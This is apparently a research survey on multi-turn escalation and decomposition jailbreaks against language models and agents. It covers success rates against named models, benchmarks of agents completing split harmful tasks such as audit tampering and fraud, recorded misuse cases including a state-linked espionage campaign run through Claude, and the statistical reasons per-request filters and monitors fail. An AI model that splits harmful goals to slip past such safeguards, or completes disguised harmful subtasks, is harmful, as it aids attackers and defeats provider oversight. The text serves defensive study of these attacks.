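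Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn, and conversations in the published collection of successes average a little over five messages. The study had no group of people limited to one message, so the effect of many turns can't be separated from the effect of a skilled human attacker. Some of the red teamers' tactics, such as disguising the text, don't depend on earlier turns. The results do show that a defence can stop almost all automated single prompts and still fail against a person with half an hour.

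### How newer models fare

These studies tested models from 2023 and 2024. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn methods under equal conditions on 159 HarmBench tasks. Each method could exchange at most ten messages with the target model and couldn't start over, and an attempt counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of tasks against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and on 18.3% against GPT-5, from 2025. X-Teaming, in which several models plan and carry out the attack together, had the highest success rate against GPT-5, at 25.2%. The improvement is large, though some of it may come from the classifiers that OpenAI runs around GPT-5 rather than from the model itself.

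Smaller open models remain easy targets. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) reports that 69.6% of 7,525 generated Crescendo attacks on four open models succeeded. The attacking model had only 8 billion parameters, so the attack doesn't need a strong model. However, a single automated judge decided which attacks succeeded, and such judges can count too many attacks as successes.

For commercial models on sale in early 2026, the broadest comparison comes from Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need protection. They tested each model with single prompts and with multi-turn attacks. Here are the success rates that Cisco and SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported for six of the models:

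| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 look about equally safe on single prompts, with Opus 4.6 looking slightly worse. In longer conversations, GPT-5.4 failed 1.5 times as often as Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed on most multi-turn attacks, so resistance to such attacks still varied widely between companies in 2026.

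Nova 2 Lite resisted single-prompt attacks much less well than multi-turn ones. If the multi-turn attacks had opened with the same single prompts and then continued, they would have succeeded at least as often, so the two tests must have differed in more than length. Conley and Chang describe the multi-turn attacks as iterative pressure, which may cover repeated rewording as well as escalation.

Public evidence on escalation is more limited for later models. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", but gives no figure. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well in multi-turn tests as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Each company chooses its own test conversations, so these statements can't be used to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.

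*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an independent test of three recent Anthropic models, ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The most effective attack, which keeps revising a request along several branches, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Under this report's definitions, that attack is persistent rewording, not escalation. Fable 5.1 came after Fable 5, so the newest model in a series is not necessarily the most resistant.

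### More turns or more attempts?

Someone who sends ten messages has ten chances to succeed, so a higher success rate than with a single message doesn't prove that the conversation itself helps. Researchers disagree about how much it does.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn attack conversations with single adversarial prompts that a separate program wrote for the same harmful goals. With one attempt counted for each, the conversations succeeded more often, but part of the difference may reflect how good that program was at writing prompts.

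Better evidence comes from tests that limit the attacker's attempts. When Zhang and colleagues cut retries and stopped the attacker from starting over, several methods succeeded much less often. ActorBreaker's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, which suggests that it relied heavily on retries. Crescendo's rate went from 74.2% to 79.3% against GPT-4o and from 24.1% to 24.8% against GPT-5, so it hardly needed the extra attempts. The swear-word experiment also suggests that escalation can work without retries, since each of its results is a probability for one fixed conversation.

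Skeptics can point to attacks that succeed before any escalation. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held five conversations with each of three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Four of the fifteen succeeded, three of them in the first round. Only in the fourth, with GPT-5.2, did the attacker meet a firm refusal and then succeed by changing its approach in the second round. Four successes are little more than anecdotal evidence, but they show that a count of "multi-turn successes" can mislead by including attacks that worked in the first round. The successful attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar generated were also short, averaging 3.3 turns out of a possible eight.

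*M2S* (2025) condensed successful human multi-turn jailbreaks into one prompt each and reported that they kept much of their effectiveness. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same when they pasted whole Crescendo conversations into one message. If the text works equally well in one message, the attack's success does not depend on the number of turns.

These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Success seems to depend on the text already in the model's context when the last request arrives, and a conversation is a convenient way to produce that text because the model writes most of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their pasted version is not a practical attack, since the attacker would have to write the model's replies. At least for Crescendo, multiple turns do seem to help more than repeated attempts alone, but they do so by building up context.

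It is hard to say how much these attacks add, because published success rates depend heavily on how success is measured. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a method named after the foot-in-the-door technique had a success rate of 86.8% against GPT-4o by its own judge, but 17.6% on the same answers when all three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their tasks, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report at least the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts from a clean conversation, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

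A direct test would give the same attackers the same number of messages, sent either in one conversation or each in a new conversation, and have the same judges score both. Li and colleagues proposed part of this test in 2024, which was to limit their red teamers to a single turn.

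## How much help attackers gain, in tests and in recorded cases

Even when every judge agrees that an attack succeeded, the attacker may not have needed the guarded model. Brown and colleagues argue that most older tests can't show whether the attacker needed it.

Some tests are too easy. Brown and colleagues used a simple ready-made jailbreak to test a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks from HarmBench, the benchmark used in several of the escalation studies. Most models, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80%.

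Other tests contain little that models refuse. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions when simply asked. An attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer directly, and Brown and colleagues criticize both earlier decomposition studies on these grounds. They report that newer models don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, and they note that Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from the weapons test. The second criticism is a little unfair, because Glukhov and colleagues were testing filters rather than the model's training, and they kept only questions that at least one filter would have blocked.

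Tests of agents have had the same problem. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran three agents on 99 malicious-user tasks from OpenAgentSafety, an earlier benchmark. When the tasks were not split, the agents completed between 30.3% and 65.7% of them and refused at most 29.3%.

Misuse uplift subtracts the weak model's own success rate, so it can be large only on tasks the weak model does badly. Brown and colleagues therefore wanted questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and a strong model without safeguards could answer.

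### From 4,800 questions to 50

They built a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to find such questions. First, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, readily rewrote multiple-choice questions from the weapons test into 4,800 more harmful and more difficult ones. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models willing to answer it (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) all chose the same option, which left 4,042. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models refused 1,227 of these. The last filter kept only questions that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five, and 50 biology questions passed.

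An appendix to the same paper gives a different count of 7,500 candidate questions, generated over three rounds. On either count, at most about 1% of the questions were kept.

The last filter left only 50 of the 1,227 questions. If the weak models had been guessing among the four options, they would have been wrong at least four times in five on about 63% of the questions, and roughly 780 would have remained. They therefore did far better than guessing on most of the questions that Claude refused. Clues in the wording of the options, a common flaw in machine-written tests, may explain some of that. But the result suggests that for most of these questions, Claude's refusal withheld little that a small open model couldn't supply.

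Brown and colleagues also looked for questions in hard mathematics and the usual jailbreak tasks, but found none that were both difficult enough and reliably refused. In cybersecurity, the pipeline yielded 15 questions.

The 50 biology questions do seem to be hard because they require skill in biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general strength in biology (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.11 for scores on the biology part of the weapons test.

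### What splitting added

In the decomposition attack, Qwen2.5-7B split each question into parts, the guarded model answered the parts separately, and Qwen2.5-7B used the answers to pick an option. Brown and colleagues compared this with three single-turn jailbreaks and with Crescendo, the escalation method. Each attack could call the guarded model up to twelve times per question. The table gives the share of the 50 questions that each attack got right. The last column shows the researchers' improved decomposition attack, in which a better-trained splitting model writes more parts.

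| Guarded model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best single-turn jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

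Splitting a task into separate questions helped most against the models that refused most often. It hardly mattered for o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it did no better than the best jailbreak, although the paper's text lists that model among those where decomposition came first. The advantage was clearest with GPT-5, where splitting succeeded nearly three times as often as the best jailbreak. OpenAI seems to have made GPT-5 much harder to jailbreak, whether in one prompt or over a conversation, but these improvements did less to stop attacks that used separate questions.

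The proper baseline for uplift is the weak model's score when it works alone. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, answered the parts and combined the answers itself, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of parts. Against a baseline of about 30%, the uplift is roughly 16 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 21 with GPT-5. The 43-point rise on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 3.0% to 46.0%, overstates the uplift because a model that refuses scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

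With o3-mini it is about 51 points. That model gave attackers the most help of these three, and anyone could have gotten nearly all of that help by asking directly. Misuse uplift measures how much the guarded model adds, so isolating the effect of splitting the task requires a comparison with direct questions and with other attacks on the same model.

Among the guarded models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% of the subquestions and GPT-5 only 48.3%. The attack succeeded more often against models that answered more of them. Either the requests were split so poorly that many subquestions still looked harmful, or the models tended to refuse questions on the whole subject. A more skilful attacker could presumably get more answers, which is a reason to treat these success rates as low estimates of what splitting can do.

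The gains do not seem to come simply from splitting a question giving the models more room to reason. Brown and colleagues tested this explanation with ordinary questions from the weapons test, which GPT-4.1 answers directly, and splitting did worse than asking the question outright. On the 50 refused questions, direct requests to the same model got no answers, and splitting got more right as the number of parts grew. Extra reasoning should have helped on both sets.

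The control also shows that when a question is split, the weak model makes mistakes both in writing the smaller questions and in using the answers. Splitting is therefore worthwhile for the attacker only when they can't get the whole question answered directly. This may explain why jailbreaks worked better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which would answer the whole question with little persuasion.

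A further control tested whether the improved splitting model had also learned some biology. Used with Qwen2.5-7B and no strong model, it scored between 29.6% and 32.4%, about the same as before, so its advantage came from asking better questions.

### How far the 50 questions reach

Like those in the weapons test, these questions are multiple-choice, which favours the attacker. The answer key for each question is the option that three language models agreed on. No expert checked it, so a mistake shared by all three would count as correct. With 50 questions, chance in which ones survived the filters could move a success rate near 50% by about seven points either way. That is larger than the paper's reported margins of two or three points, and larger than several of the gaps between attacks in the table.

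The filters also determined some of the results in advance. Weak models do badly on these questions because the researchers removed the ones they did well on, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses them because the researchers kept only questions that a Claude model refused. The test can show that splitting recovers answers when a refusal withholds something valuable, but not how often that happens. The filters removed 99% of the candidates, which suggests that such cases are uncommon, at least among questions that a language model can write on request.

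In cybersecurity the uplift was smaller. Models refused the 15 questions less often to begin with, so splitting had less to recover.

The most important limit is the choice of weak model. Qwen2.5-7B has 7 billion parameters, and attackers can download much stronger models. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four of these, using six parts per question:

| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
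|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B did worse alone partly because they refused some of the questions. Uplift is defined relative to a weak model without safeguards, so these two baselines are too low. The Qwen models are a better guide to uplift. Access to GPT-5 added about 10 points with Qwen2.5-72B and nothing with Qwen3-235B. Brown and colleagues did less tuning in this experiment than in the main one, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the uplift from GPT-5 clearly depends on which model the attacker already has.

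The paper gives several reasons why a guarded model might still help someone who owns an equally good one. The company may run its model on faster hardware. If the attacker's own copy writes one token per second and the company's writes a hundred, access to the company's lets the attacker try a hundred times as much in the same time. The company may also connect its model to tools or private data, or its model may be better at one part of the work, such as long chains of reasoning, despite being worse overall. Finally, a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, who would gain more from the guarded model than another strong model would. These reasons are plausible, but the paper's experiments don't measure any of these effects.

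### Agents that carry out the task

Kothamasu and colleagues went beyond quiz questions and tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks in a simulated company with working software for databases, files, messages and code. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in eight categories, and almost half the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. They wrote 101 templates by hand. Each is a diagram of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so that no single step could accomplish the goal. Software filled in the details, a language model worded the tasks, and the researchers checked each one.

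Each agent received every task twice, once as a single request and once split by a language model into three to nine subtasks, averaging six. The researchers cleared the agent's history between subtasks, as though a different customer were making each request, so only the files and records the agent had left behind connected the subtasks. A task counted as complete only if every required change had taken place.

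| Agent | Refused, whole | Completed, whole | Refused, split | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

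GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the two strongest commercial models, completed fewer split tasks than the small models from the same companies. Safety training accounts for part of this, since these two models refused most often and refusing any one subtask counts as refusing the whole task. But refusals explain only 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 26% of Opus 5's. In the rest, the agents tried the task and made mistakes. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed these mistakes to overthinking. That is fragile protection, because the next version of a model may not overthink.

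Most of the subtasks looked harmless. Three safety filters that were not used to build the benchmark each checked all 1,522 subtasks individually and passed between 96.5% and 97.3% of them. With six subtasks per task, about one task in six would contain a subtask flagged by a given filter if the flags fell at random.

This is better evidence than the biology questions because the tasks end in an action, and because rules that inspect the company's records decide about three quarters of the required conditions. GPT-4o judged the others and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150. However, the larger models ran each task only once. The agent also starts with access to the company's systems, so the results apply more to a dishonest employee than to an outsider who first has to break in.

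Kothamasu and colleagues included a weak model for comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with its refusal training removed. It refused no tasks but completed none, so the usual formula counts the whole success rate as uplift, which is 48 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. The result again depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3, an open model that anyone can download, completed 53.0% of the split tasks, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 did. On this benchmark, an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 on his own computers would gain nothing from using either of the other two models. He would need expensive hardware, but no company would be reading his requests.

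### Do larger models give more away?

Uplift shrinks if weak models keep improving and grows if guarded models improve faster. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. They observe that a model's training text may contain all the pieces of a harmful procedure without containing the procedure itself. A larger model reproduces each piece more accurately, so someone who collects the pieces gets a better result.

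They put this as a bound. Suppose an attacker asks k permitted questions and combines the answers. Let R be the probability that the combination is forbidden, and let R\* be the same probability if the answers came from an ideal predictor of the training text. Let Δ be the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts an answer than the ideal predictor does, on average. Then

|R − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

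With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.22. If ideal answers would combine into something forbidden 60% of the time, the model's answers will do so 38% to 82% of the time. Larger models have a smaller excess loss, so the range narrows around 60%.

The bound does not imply that the risk rises with size, since a small model's risk could start above R\* and fall as the model grows. The bound is also loose in practice, because Δ covers a whole answer. If a model's excess loss is only 0.01 per token, a 50-token answer has Δ = 0.5, and for five questions the right-hand side is greater than 1, which permits any probability. The theorem also treats the model purely as a predictor of text, but a model that has learned to refuse departs from the training text by design.

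So the argument depends on the experiments. In the first, Liao and colleagues took 100 how-to instructions from WikiHow and broke each into separate facts. They trained very small language models on text that included these facts but not the instructions. Wider models assigned higher probability to the missing instructions than narrower ones did, and the gap between the missing instructions and a control set also grew with width. This supports the proposed mechanism, though only in models far smaller than any commercial one.

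The second experiment used real models and 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of twelve fields. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed split each goal into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. Only the answering model varied. The eight answering models included three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3, both open model families. For each pair of answering models, four language models judged which final text would help someone pursuing the goal more in practice, and a verdict required three votes.

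Within both families, the larger models' answers generally led to more helpful text. Size mattered less between families because refusals also affected the results. DeepSeek's chat model declined 11.1% of the neutral questions outright, the most of any model, and often lost to open models that declined fewer. GPT-5.2 declined only 1.8% outright. On another 19.2% it gave some useful information along with a warning or a partial refusal, and it still did well in the comparisons. An answer that first declines and then explains the subject in general terms may reassure the developer while withholding little from the attacker.

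However, the judges agreed poorly. In the comparison between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, all four chose the same winner for only 123 of the 600 goals, and a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, came to 0.066. No human checked the verdicts. When the judges scored each text separately on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, led to an average of 0.85, against 0.98 for GPT-5.2. Because even such a small model comes close to the maximum, the scale has little room to show differences between models.

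The study ranks the answering models but does not measure misuse uplift, because Liao and colleagues did not run the 14-billion-parameter model without help or give the harmful goals directly to any model. An unguarded small model might manage many of the goals alone, a flaw that Brown and colleagues found in older tests.

### Recorded cases

Researchers can measure how much a strong model helps by rerunning a test without it, but they can't do this with a real crime. As evidence that splitting the task mattered, a recorded case is only as strong as the evidence that the provider would have refused the whole goal, that the separate requests looked acceptable, and that the attacker needed the answers. Recorded cases also lean towards failed attacks, because providers write about the misuse they notice and are less likely to notice a well-split attack.

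The literature on decomposition relies on three cases from 2025, although much more misuse has been reported. A public malware catalogue lists 37 numbered threat groups under *Countering misuse of AI*, a report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. Police said he had used ChatGPT and described it as the first such incident on American soil. Brown and colleagues present the case as an example of misuse spread across harmless-looking questions. According to press reports, one of his questions was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

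The case is weak evidence about splitting. Nothing in their account suggests that he divided up a plan to avoid a refusal, and people who plan anything, lawful or not, ask separate questions as they occur to them. A search engine could have told him whether fireworks were legal, so for that question at least the uplift was close to zero. The case does show how little information a filter would have had if it had checked each question alone.

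The second case comes from a February 2025 threat report by OpenAI. Some users applied for remote jobs under false identities and used the company's models at "each step of the recruitment process". Brown and colleagues interpret this as decomposition, in which the harmful task was getting the job by fraud and the parts were requests such as drafting a cover letter or answering an interview question.

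Here each request was acceptable alone, but the applicants didn't need to split the work to disguise it. An application already consists of separate documents, and honest applicants ask for the same help with them. Even the full set of requests from one applicant would look like an ordinary job search, because the fraud was that the applicant did not exist. To detect it, a provider would need to notice the same people applying under many names. The fraudsters probably didn't need a strong model, since small open models write passable cover letters. They probably gained speed and volume.

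The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the strongest of the three. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

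According to Brown and colleagues' reading of the full report, the attackers split each intrusion into many requests that looked plausible when Claude "evaluated [them] in isolation", and they kept track of the work across sessions. This is decomposition as the literature uses the term, and Claude would surely have refused to help if the attackers had stated their goal openly.

But according to Paul, Weiss, the attackers also lied to Claude, convincing it that it was working for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Security firms do make such requests, so the lie alone might have got many of them answered. Splitting the task alone might have done so too, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The case resembles an agent at work more than a series of questions to a chatbot, so DecompBench, which tests agents, is the closest laboratory comparison. Its agents refused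 nearly all the harmful tasks when they were whole but did them when they were split, though those tasks were much simpler than a real intrusion.

Some observers doubted the account. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Attack Story The Big Lie*, pointed out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security companies usually release so that others can search their own networks, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and fingerprints of their files. Without these, outsiders can't check the figure of 80 to 90%, or whether the group depended on Claude as much as the report implies. The omission doesn't show that the account is a lie, because a company may have reasons to withhold such details, including the privacy of victims. How much uplift the group gained depends on how much it needed Claude. A state-sponsored group presumably has skilled people and could run open models,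 so Claude may have saved it labour without letting it do anything it couldn't have done before.

Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that account-level action can work against a split attack, but they note that Anthropic did not say how the group had spread its activity across accounts.

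## Why judging each request alone fails

A per-request filter uses only the text of the request. If attackers and ordinary users send the same text equally often, the text is no evidence about who sent it, and analyzing it more closely cannot help tell them apart. This follows from elementary probability, so it applies to any classifier, however large.

### When the text is no evidence

In the detective novel example, suppose one reader in 10,000 is trying to work out the murderer's name from separate questions. One in ten of these readers asks the chatbot when the last train left, and so does one in ten ordinary readers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that someone who sends a request x is an attacker:

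P(A|x) / P(U|x) = [P(x|A) / P(x|U)] · [P(A) / P(U)],

where A is an attacker and U an ordinary user. The last factor is the prior odds, which are 1 to 9,999 before anyone asks anything. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often attackers send x than ordinary users do. For the train question it is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 9,999 afterwards.

A classifier calculates its score from the text, so the same text gets the same score whoever sends it. If attackers and benign users send the same texts at the same rates, their scores have the same distribution, and the AUC is 0.5. Training the classifier on more attacks changes both groups' scores in the same way. Sun and colleagues write that better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve the ambiguity.

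By contrast, the chatbot can refuse a request for the murderer's name without knowing who is asking, because the publisher wants nobody to have that answer.

This argument applies to single requests but not to combinations of them. Suppose one in ten ordinary readers asks about the train and, independently, one in ten asks who owned a key to the library. Then one in a hundred asks both. Attackers ask each question at the same rate as ordinary readers, but if the attackers who ask about the train are the same ones who ask about the key, one attacker in ten asks both. Each question alone still has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the pair has a ratio of 10. A context-aware defence relies on this kind of evidence, though Sun and colleagues show that even a complete history of requests has limits when nobody can tell which accounts belong together.

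### Rare attackers

In practice, attackers may favour certain questions or wordings, so the ratio is often somewhat above 1. But because attackers are rare, even strong evidence may not be enough.

When attacks were rare, almost all the alarms from the hypothetical monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate were false. A much better monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has nearly the same problem. Among a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, it flags 90 attackers and 9,999 ordinary users, so only about 0.9% of the flagged users are attackers. By Bayes' rule, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the odds that a user is an attacker from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999. For half of the flagged users to be attackers at the same recall, the monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 ordinary users.

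Engineers who build systems to detect computer break-ins have long had this problem, and Sun and colleagues cite a 2000 paper that calls it the base-rate fallacy. One remedy is to use the first flag only to decide who gets a closer look. If a second check had the same recall and false-positive rate and made its mistakes independently, about 45% of the users flagged by both would be attackers. But a second check that reads the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, and it can't help if the text contains no evidence.

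### What detectors manage in tests

Sun and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which ordinary users ask for the same things as the attacker. They collected 11,393 ordinary requests for the 365 pieces of functionality that make up 91 harmful programming tasks. They kept an ordinary request only if its answer passed the same automated tests as the answer to the attacker's request.

Two of their detectors read only the current request. One looks at patterns of words and characters, and the other is Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM. The word detector had an AUC of 0.99 and Granite Guardian 0.72 when separating requests for these pieces from unrelated traffic. Their AUCs were 0.49 and 0.50, about chance, when separating the attacker's requests from ordinary requests for the same pieces. The detectors could often recognise requests for the pieces, but couldn't tell whether an attacker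 had sent them.

At first, the word detector seemed to distinguish attackers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. Sun and colleagues traced this to a 162-character introduction that appeared in every ordinary request but in none of the attacker's. Once they deleted it, the detector did no better than chance. Other detector tests may have similar flaws that nobody has noticed.

The researchers then required each filter to refuse no more than 1% of the ordinary requests for the same pieces and no more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, Granite Guardian nearly reached its limit on unrelated traffic and stopped none of the attacks. Because the researchers matched the ordinary requests to the attackers' requests, the experiment shows what happens if ordinary users want the same things as attackers, but not how often they do.

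Brown and colleagues ran a less extreme test with Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta. The classifier had to distinguish prompts derived from their refused questions, which they labelled harmful, from prompts derived from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions models readily answer. Its AUC was 0.60 for subtasks from decomposition attacks and 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training the classifier on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. These conditions favoured the defender, because the same attacking model wrote both the training and test prompts.

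An AUC of 0.76 allows very little recall at a low false-positive rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.76 would catch about 9% of the harmful subtasks while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. At the same false-positive rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.60 would catch between 2% and 3%, and one with an AUC of 0.89, the figure for jailbreaks after training, would catch about 28%.

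The test may understate or overstate the classifier's accuracy. The harmless prompts also concerned dangerous subjects, so they were harder to tell from attacks than most ordinary messages. But a language model had rewritten the refused questions, and the classifier may have detected traces of that model's style, much as the word detector detected the shared introduction.

The three guard models in DecompBench, a test of agents by Kothamasu and colleagues, let through about 97% of the isolated subtasks. A person who judged a random sample of 150 subtasks agreed with the models on 94.7%, 98.7% and 97.3% of them. Seen alone, one step of a fraud in a simulated company looks like ordinary office work to a person too, so training the guard models to agree more closely with human judgement of single steps would not make them catch more.

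The 97% figure partly reflects how well the researchers' program split the tasks, since they had instructed it to make each step look harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that filters readily refuse the steps of a cruder split. They did not run the filters on a comparison set of honest office tasks, so it is impossible to say whether the 3% of subtasks that the filters flagged exceeds their ordinary rate of false alarms.

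Some filters look for strange text instead of harmful meaning. A perplexity filter, for example, measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so it can detect the near-gibberish strings in many early automated jailbreaks. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts in fluent, ordinary language from more than 40 public sources. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records. Subtasks from a decomposition attack are also ordinary text, and their content is usually harmless, so there is even less for such a filter to detect.

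### Why GPT-5 answered half the parts

Trained refusal also depends on the text of a request, so when the parts of a harmful question arrive one at a time, the model decides whether to refuse each part separately. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the harmful questions when asked directly and 48.3% of the subquestions. The researchers had chosen the whole questions because they were openly harmful, while the subquestions mostly resembled ones a student might ask.

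The researchers also looked at how Llama 3 8B, a small open model, represents these texts internally. The jailbreak prompts lay close to the refused questions, while most of the subquestions lay close to the questions that models answer. Splitting a question into more parts moved the subquestions even closer to the answered questions.

GPT-5 still refused about half of the subquestions, although it does not refuse medical questions in general. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 0.0% refusal rate for GPT-5 on 4,723 medical and biomedical text questions. The subquestions must therefore have differed from ordinary medical questions in some way that GPT-5 could detect, probably because many of them still concerned a dangerous subject. In terms of Bayes' rule, their likelihood ratio was above 1. But a legitimate researcher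 on the same subject would send similar questions, and the test did not measure how many of these GPT-5 would have refused.

### What escalation leaves for a filter to catch

The argument from likelihood ratios doesn't apply to multi-turn escalation, which ends in a forbidden answer. The provider wants nobody to have that answer, so an output filter that recognises it can block it without judging who is asking.

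Checking answers has drawbacks, though. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider can check a request while the model is still processing it, so the user notices no delay. To check an answer, the provider must either hold the text back, which makes the user wait, or show it as the model writes it and risk blocking it only after the user has read the important part.

A filter that judges each step alone could stop some decomposition attacks before they reach their goal. According to Pramod and colleagues, an agent working through a split task often does something harmful in itself, such as obtaining someone's password, several steps before the end. Such a filter fails against the remaining attacks, because their steps are all things that honest people also ask for.

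### The price of refusing dual-use requests

Refusing dual-use requests from everyone can stop some decomposition attacks without identifying the attackers, because an attacker needs every piece. If a provider refused 10% of requests at random, a task with six necessary pieces would fail 47% of the time. But ordinary users would also have 10% of their requests refused, and an attacker who could ask three times for each piece would complete more than 99% of the tasks.

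A provider could refuse fewer ordinary requests by blocking only one necessary piece of each harmful task, the piece that ordinary users request least. In Sun and colleagues' data, doing this for all 91 tasks would still block 1,998 of the 11,393 ordinary requests, or 17.5%. Even this result would require a complete list of harmful tasks and their pieces, which no provider has.

If 1% of ordinary requests were for such pieces, refusing 17.5% of that 1% would affect fewer than two in a thousand ordinary requests. But those refusals would fall on the people who work in the field, such as toxicologists and security engineers.

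Whether a provider should turn away ordinary users to stop an attacker depends on the stakes. If one sender in 10,000 is an attacker, refusing a request does more good than harm only if helping that attacker would do about 10,000 times as much damage as turning away one ordinary user. Damage the attacker could have done without the answer doesn't count. A request that might contribute to an epidemic could meet that condition, but one that might contribute to a forged invoice probably wouldn't.

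Providers have accepted refusing some harmless requests in parts of biology and cybersecurity. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals in biology, describes two common policies. One refuses broad categories of biological content as a precaution, and the other allows more but restricts some of the most dangerous information too little. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took the first approach.

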